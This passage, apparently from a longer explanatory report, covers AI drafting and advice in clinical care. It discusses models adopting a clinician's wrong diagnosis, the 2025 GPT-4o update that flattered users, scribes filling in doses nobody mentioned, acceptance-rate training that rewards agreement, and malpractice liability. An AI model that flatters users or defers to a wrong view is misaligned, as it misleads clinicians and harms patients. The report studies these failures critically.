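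After models received the expert reasoning, the share of runs in which they listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Models also included the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain probably came from copying, since the clinician had supplied the answer.

Misleading reasoning lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, with a clear drop in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o, one of the oldest models in the study, fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting was unaffected. On average, models also repeated 32% of the clinician's potentially fatal next steps in at least one of 20 runs. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to about 5% and retained 73% of the helpful steps.

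Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician dispute the models' diagnoses. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one every time, but it also switched from a right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. GPT-5, when set to reason before answering, switched to the wrong diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but it switched to the right one in just 26% to 28% of cases.

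The study did not include the newest models of late 2026, which may resist bad input better, and it used scripted clinician reasoning. But its main result, that agreement between an AI and a clinician is weak evidence that either is right, is likely to apply wherever the AI reads the clinician's opinion first.

Suppose a doctor and an AI assess the same 200 patients. The doctor assesses 140 correctly and the AI 170, including 120 that both assess correctly. Both get ten wrong, and they give the same wrong answer for four of those.

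| How the AI reaches its answer | Patients on whom they agree | Agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| It never sees the doctor's answer | 124 | 120 (97%) |
| It adopts her answer in half of the cases where they would have disagreed | 162 | 130 (80%) |
| It always adopts her answer | 200 | 140 (70%) |

As the AI copies the doctor more often, agreement rises from 62% to 100%, but an answer they agree on becomes less likely to be right. In the last row, the AI adds nothing to the doctor's judgment. Likewise, when a doctor accepts the AI's draft without thinking, the approval adds no evidence that the draft is right.

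If a doctor mentions a wrong diagnosis and then accepts it when the AI repeats it, the record shows a success. Training on many such cases would reward the AI for repeating what doctors already believe. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, cites research showing that preference training doesn't always make models more agreeable. Whether they become more or less agreeable depends on the bias in people's choices. A developer therefore needs to know how often clinicians accepted advice because it matched their own view.

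Lopez and colleagues suggest getting the AI's opinion before giving it the clinician's, at least with models that are easily swayed. In their tests, telling the model that the clinician was unsure also restored most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading input, while keeping the benefit of expert input.

### Acceptance rate as a target

A vendor can raise its acceptance rate by improving its recommendations, which reliably helps patients. It can also raise the rate in ways that don't reliably help them, such as making only obvious recommendations, writing more persuasively, repeating the doctor's own opinion or making rejection take more clicks.

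Suppose one version of an AI scribe leaves the gabapentin frequency blank when nobody has mentioned it, and another fills in "three times a day". Doctors accept the first version's drafts unchanged less often because they have to edit them. They can sign the second version's drafts with one click, even for patients whose kidneys can't clear that much of the drug. A developer who chose the version with the higher acceptance rate would therefore choose the more dangerous one.

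OpenAI had a similar problem with the general public. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and a small user trial, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Doctors may be harder to flatter than the public, but they also have less time to question an answer they like.

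Acceptance rates can also make a good AI look bad. In the Cedars-Sinai study described earlier, the AI and the physician agreed in 56.8% of visits, as Epocrates reports, which could look like a mediocre acceptance rate. But expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendation better in 20.8% of visits and the physician's better in 11.3%. The researchers also didn't know whether the physicians had looked at the AI's advice, according to the abstract of *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (2025). In Kenya, a model trained on the responses to red alerts would have learned to withhold advice that a panel of experts mostly considered sound.

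Expert review has its own biases. The Cedars-Sinai reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI (HCPLive, 2025), so their opinions of AI could have influenced their ratings. Hiding the source removes that problem, but reviewers can still favor advice that reads well.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, asked physicians to choose the best of three treatment plans for each of 100 patients, without telling them who or what had written each plan. The physicians chose the plan from a simpler model 51.2% of the time, the plan from a further-trained model 26.2% of the time, and the treating physician's original plan 22.7% of the time. The further-trained model had scored slightly higher on accuracy (77.1% against 76.7%) and invented facts less often, but the physicians found the simpler model's reasoning clearer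 and its plans more practical.

The reviewers may have been right. The researchers measured a model's accuracy by how often it matched the original physicians' decisions, and those were the decisions the reviewers liked least. Nobody could tell which plans were best without knowing which patients went on to have a baby.

Outcomes come closest to what patients care about, but detecting a change in them takes far more cases than detecting a change in the error rate. Suppose a new version of the scribe cuts the share of wrong orders from 6% to 3%. Pharmacists who reviewed about 750 orders from each version, without knowing which was which, would have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the same improvement cut serious harm from 1% to 0.7% of patients, the hospital would need to randomly assign about 15,000 patients to each version to detect it as reliably. The vendor might replace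 the model before the hospital had those results.

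## Who is answerable after approval?

Suppose the patient in the gabapentin case broke a hip when she fell, three weeks after the doctor dismissed the kidney warning and signed the order. She could sue the doctor, the hospital, the company that sells the EHR and the company that built the AI. In the United States, courts would decide who pays, mostly under state malpractice and negligence law, which long predates AI-drafted orders.

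### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

To win a malpractice case, a patient has to show that the doctor owed her a duty, fell below the standard of care, and injured her as a result. The standard of care is what a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty would have done in the same circumstances, so a doctor can be wrong without being negligent. In the Stanford policy brief *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) explain that the patient must show that the doctor's decision to follow the software's advice, or to depart from it, was "unreasonable".

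The doctor in the gabapentin case followed wrong advice from the scribe and rejected correct advice from the kidney-dosing service. A court would ask whether a careful doctor would have checked the kidney result before signing the drafted dose. Most careful doctors probably would have, so "the software wrote it" would be a weak defence. The court would ask a similar question about the rejected warning, but the patient's lawyer could also use the record to show that the warning came before the signature.

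The doctor's legal position also depends on whether the AI recommended ordinary or unusual care:

| What the AI advised | What the doctor did | Her likely position if the patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care, and right | Rejected it | Weak, unless she had a good reason |
| Ordinary care, but wrong for this patient | Followed it | Weak if a careful doctor would have noticed |
| Unusual care, and wrong | Followed it | Weak, because few of her colleagues would have done the same |
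| Unusual care, and right | Gave ordinary care instead | Fairly strong, even if the AI's plan would have worked better |

Doctors therefore have a legal reason to ignore good advice when it is unconventional. That could change as more doctors use AI, and Mello and Guha think courts may one day fault a hospital for not adopting such tools. A psychiatrist writing in KevinMD (2026), a site for opinion pieces by clinicians, argues that a prudent psychiatrist's duties increasingly include overseeing AI.

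The table applies general principles, and courts have tested very little of it.

### What courts have decided

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside health care. The courts did not appear to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so rulings on older programs may affect AI cases too.

One of the closest precedents is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in May 2023. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart screening after his father died of a congenital heart defect. Clinic staff sent his measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result normal or abnormal. It labelled his heart ultrasound normal. A clinic doctor reviewed the report but testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound film itself while Sampson was alive.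 Sampson died of an inherited heart condition seventeen days after a nurse practitioner went through the results with him.

The court revived the negligence claim against the doctors on procedural grounds, because the lower court had dismissed it without the doctors asking. The justices did not decide whether relying on the software met the standard of care.

HeartWise won on negligence. The family's own heart specialist blamed the clinic, saying it should not have given a 29-year-old a screening designed for people in their fifties. The court also held that the alleged errors concerned medical care. Such claims fall under Alabama's malpractice act, which both sides agreed did not cover HeartWise. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, attributes the win to a licensing agreement that left final decisions to doctors, but the court gave several reasons. The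 court also let the family pursue a fraud claim over HeartWise's advertising.

According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a patient alleged that a design defect in the ordering screen made by Cerner, an EHR vendor, had made the oxygen monitoring his doctor ordered start too late. His oxygen level fell unnoticed, and he suffered brain damage. He first sued the hospital and the physician, who settled, and then sued Cerner for negligent design and failure to warn. The trial court ruled for Cerner, partly because he had not identified an industry standard that the company had to meet. Mello and Guha report that the claim later survived. An EHR vendor can therefore face trial over how its software handles an order that a doctor signed.

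Neither case settles how much checking a doctor owes a patient before she approves an AI's draft.

### What mock jurors think

Because there are so few rulings, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a written case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. In one, the radiologist used no AI. In the other four, an AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and participants either were or weren't told the AI's error rate.

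When the AI had found what the radiologist missed, 72.9% judged against the radiologist in the brain-bleed case, a figure reported by AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI. With no AI, or with an AI that had also missed the bleed, the share was closer to half. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI correctly found "could be worse" for radiologists than missing it with no AI at all. Jurors were less severe when they knew how often the AI was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

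In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, the team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow mattered. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of those told that he read the scan once, with the AI's result, thought he had failed in his duty of care, compared with 53% of those told that he read it alone first and then again with the AI. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. The researchers did not explore the reasons, according to Penn State, but jurors may have seen the extra reading as a sign of care.

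These were short written cases, and participants heard no expert witnesses. A missed scan also differs from a drug warning, which a doctor may see many times a day. Still, the results suggest that disagreeing with an AI exposes a doctor to a legal risk that agreeing does not, which could push doctors towards accepting advice they doubt.

The finding on error rates matters for alerts. In the Seoul emergency department described earlier, only 28 of 382 alerts were relevant to the patient. A jury that knew this might forgive a doctor for dismissing one of the 28, while a jury that saw only the dismissed warning might not. To show this, the doctor's lawyer would need the hospital's audit data or the vendor's test results, but federal certification will soon stop requiring vendors to supply performance data for predictive tools.

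### An override reason as evidence

A doctor's recorded reason for overriding a recommendation can show that she made a judgment. Kusterbeck (2023), in *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?*, interviewed two specialists in clinical software. Dean Sittig said the record should show that the clinician saw the recommendation, thought about it and decided what to do, so that a wrong decision looks like "a judgment error" and not carelessness. David Bates advised doctors to record why a recommendation did not suit the specific patient. These are experts' opinions about what helps in a lawsuit, not findings from decided cases.

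In the gabapentin case, the doctor chose "Specialist advised this dose". Its value depends on the rest of the record:

| What the record contains | How each side could use it |
|---|---|
| The reason, and a specialist's letter recommending the dose | The doctor can show that she weighed the warning against expert advice |
| No reason | The patient's lawyer can argue that she ignored the warning, and she has only her memory to answer with |
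| The reason, but no sign of any specialist | The patient's lawyer can call the entry false and question the rest of her notes |
| The same reason for 200 warnings that month, most within two seconds | The patient's lawyer can argue that she had stopped reading them |

A reason entered without thought can do more damage than a blank one, because the other side can disprove it. Clinicians in the Saudi hospitals who typed "CCCC" to get past an alert left evidence that they had not taken it seriously. The software may be partly to blame, since a fixed list of reasons with no comment box, as in athenahealth's test version, may not include the doctor's true reason.

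Writing a specific reason for every alert would take time that doctors don't have. Bates singles out high-stakes situations such as a possible stroke. For the kidney warning, a short note would be enough: "Tolerated this dose for two years, kidney function stable, discussed drowsiness."

Software usually prompts a doctor for a reason only when she disagrees. If she accepts a wrong draft, she may have no evidence that she thought about it, unless she edited it or opened a laboratory result.

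### Two readings of the signature

On one view, approval keeps a licensed clinician responsible. The patient knows whom to sue, and that clinician can explain the decision, normally carries insurance and can lose her licence. If she could blame the AI, many injured patients might recover nothing. Mello and Guha found that people suing over software struggled unless they could identify a specific design defect and show how it caused the error, which is especially hard with an AI model. The threat of a lawsuit also gives the clinician a reason to read a draft before signing it.

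State medical boards tend to hold the physician answerable. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards issued guidance that a physician who uses AI is responsible for how she responds to its recommendations. Under the guidance, she should be able to explain why she followed the AI and should document why she departed from it.

On the other reading, approval shifts blame to someone with little power over the tool. The doctor usually did not choose the AI, can't test it, and may not know that it used an old blood test. The hospital decides how many drafts she has to review and often gives her less time than careful checking takes. Holding her responsible does little to prevent the next error if the cause lies in the model or her schedule. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association argues physicians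 shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

The association represents the people it wants to protect, but the experiments on wrong advice support part of its argument. At least 13 of 20 primary care physicians missed each faulty message draft. If most competent doctors would miss an error, a doctor who misses it may have met the standard of care. The patient would then lose her case against the doctor and have to prove that the software was defective instead. So the doctor's signature may not secure compensation when the AI's mistake was hardest to see. A court could still decide that the usual level of checking was too low.

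### How the bill could be divided

The fall might have several causes, each under a different party's control:

| Party | Possible fault in the gabapentin case | Main difficulty for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Signed without checking kidney function | Proving that a careful doctor would have checked |
| Hospital | Turned off a dosing rule, or gave her too many drafts to review | Linking a policy or workload to this one error |
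| EHR vendor | Matched the draft to the wrong item, or hid the warning in a closed panel | Showing that the design was defective |
| AI developer | Built a scribe that fills in a frequency nobody mentioned | Explaining how the model went wrong, and getting past contract terms |

Developers have further defences. Courts have been reluctant to apply product liability law to software because it isn't a tangible object. Federal law also blocks some state claims about FDA-cleared devices. Bettelheim quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who sees courts moving towards holding AI companies responsible, but he was describing AI generally. Mello and Guha's less encouraging findings came from injury cases decided by early 2024.

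Suppose a jury sets damages at $1 million and assigns 40% of the fault to the doctor, 30% to the hospital, 10% to the EHR vendor and 20% to the AI developer, but the developer has a legal defence and pays nothing. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient might collect $800,000. In a state that lets her collect the full amount from any of them, the other three would have to cover the remaining $200,000.

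Contracts can move the cost again through indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. Mello and Guha suggest that developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. They thought in 2024 that hospitals could bargain for such terms because many developers were competing for their business. But vendors may resist broad promises, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. The KevinMD article criticises terms that put all the risk from a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. Doctors seldom negotiate these contracts. The American Medical Association's liability framework of October 2026 therefore targets vendors' indemnification clauses, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

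In November the association went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. It wants any organisation that requires doctors to use a particular product to be held responsible for harmful errors that result. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes new monitoring duties that don't reflect a product's actual risk.

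How much protection such a law gives could depend on the words "as intended". Epic and Microsoft both expect clinicians to review drafted orders. A vendor could argue that a doctor who missed an error had not reviewed the draft properly, and so had not used the product as intended. A law that also defined adequate review, as Utah's draft does, would leave less room for that argument. But very broad protection would weaken the doctor's legal reason to check.

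### When no clinician approves

In Utah's renewal pilot, most patients will eventually receive prescriptions that no clinician has approved. Doctronic has said it has malpractice insurance covering its AI, so an injured patient could bring a claim against an insured company. The state's agreement relaxes certain rules for the company, but this alone does not stop a patient from suing.

She would still have to prove fault, and it isn't clear by what standard. A court could compare the AI's decision with what a careful physician would have done, or ask whether the company had designed and tested its software carefully. The Alabama case shows why the choice matters. HeartWise escaped the negligence claim partly because the alleged errors were medical and the state's malpractice act did not cover the company. An AI that prescribes alone makes medical decisions without being a doctor, so its maker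 might try the same defence in a state with similar law.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves other defences in place and does not specify how defendants should share the cost.

Licensing would give regulators another way to hold a prescribing AI accountable, but organised medicine opposes it. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in March proposed model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing. It also proposed prohibiting the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In November the association adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, which it discusses in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* Most members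 of Utah's medical licensing board had already asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot.

The AI has no licence for a medical board to suspend. A board could investigate the physicians who check a sample of renewals, but they may never have seen the one that harmed the patient. The state could end its agreement with the company, which would protect later patients but not compensate her.
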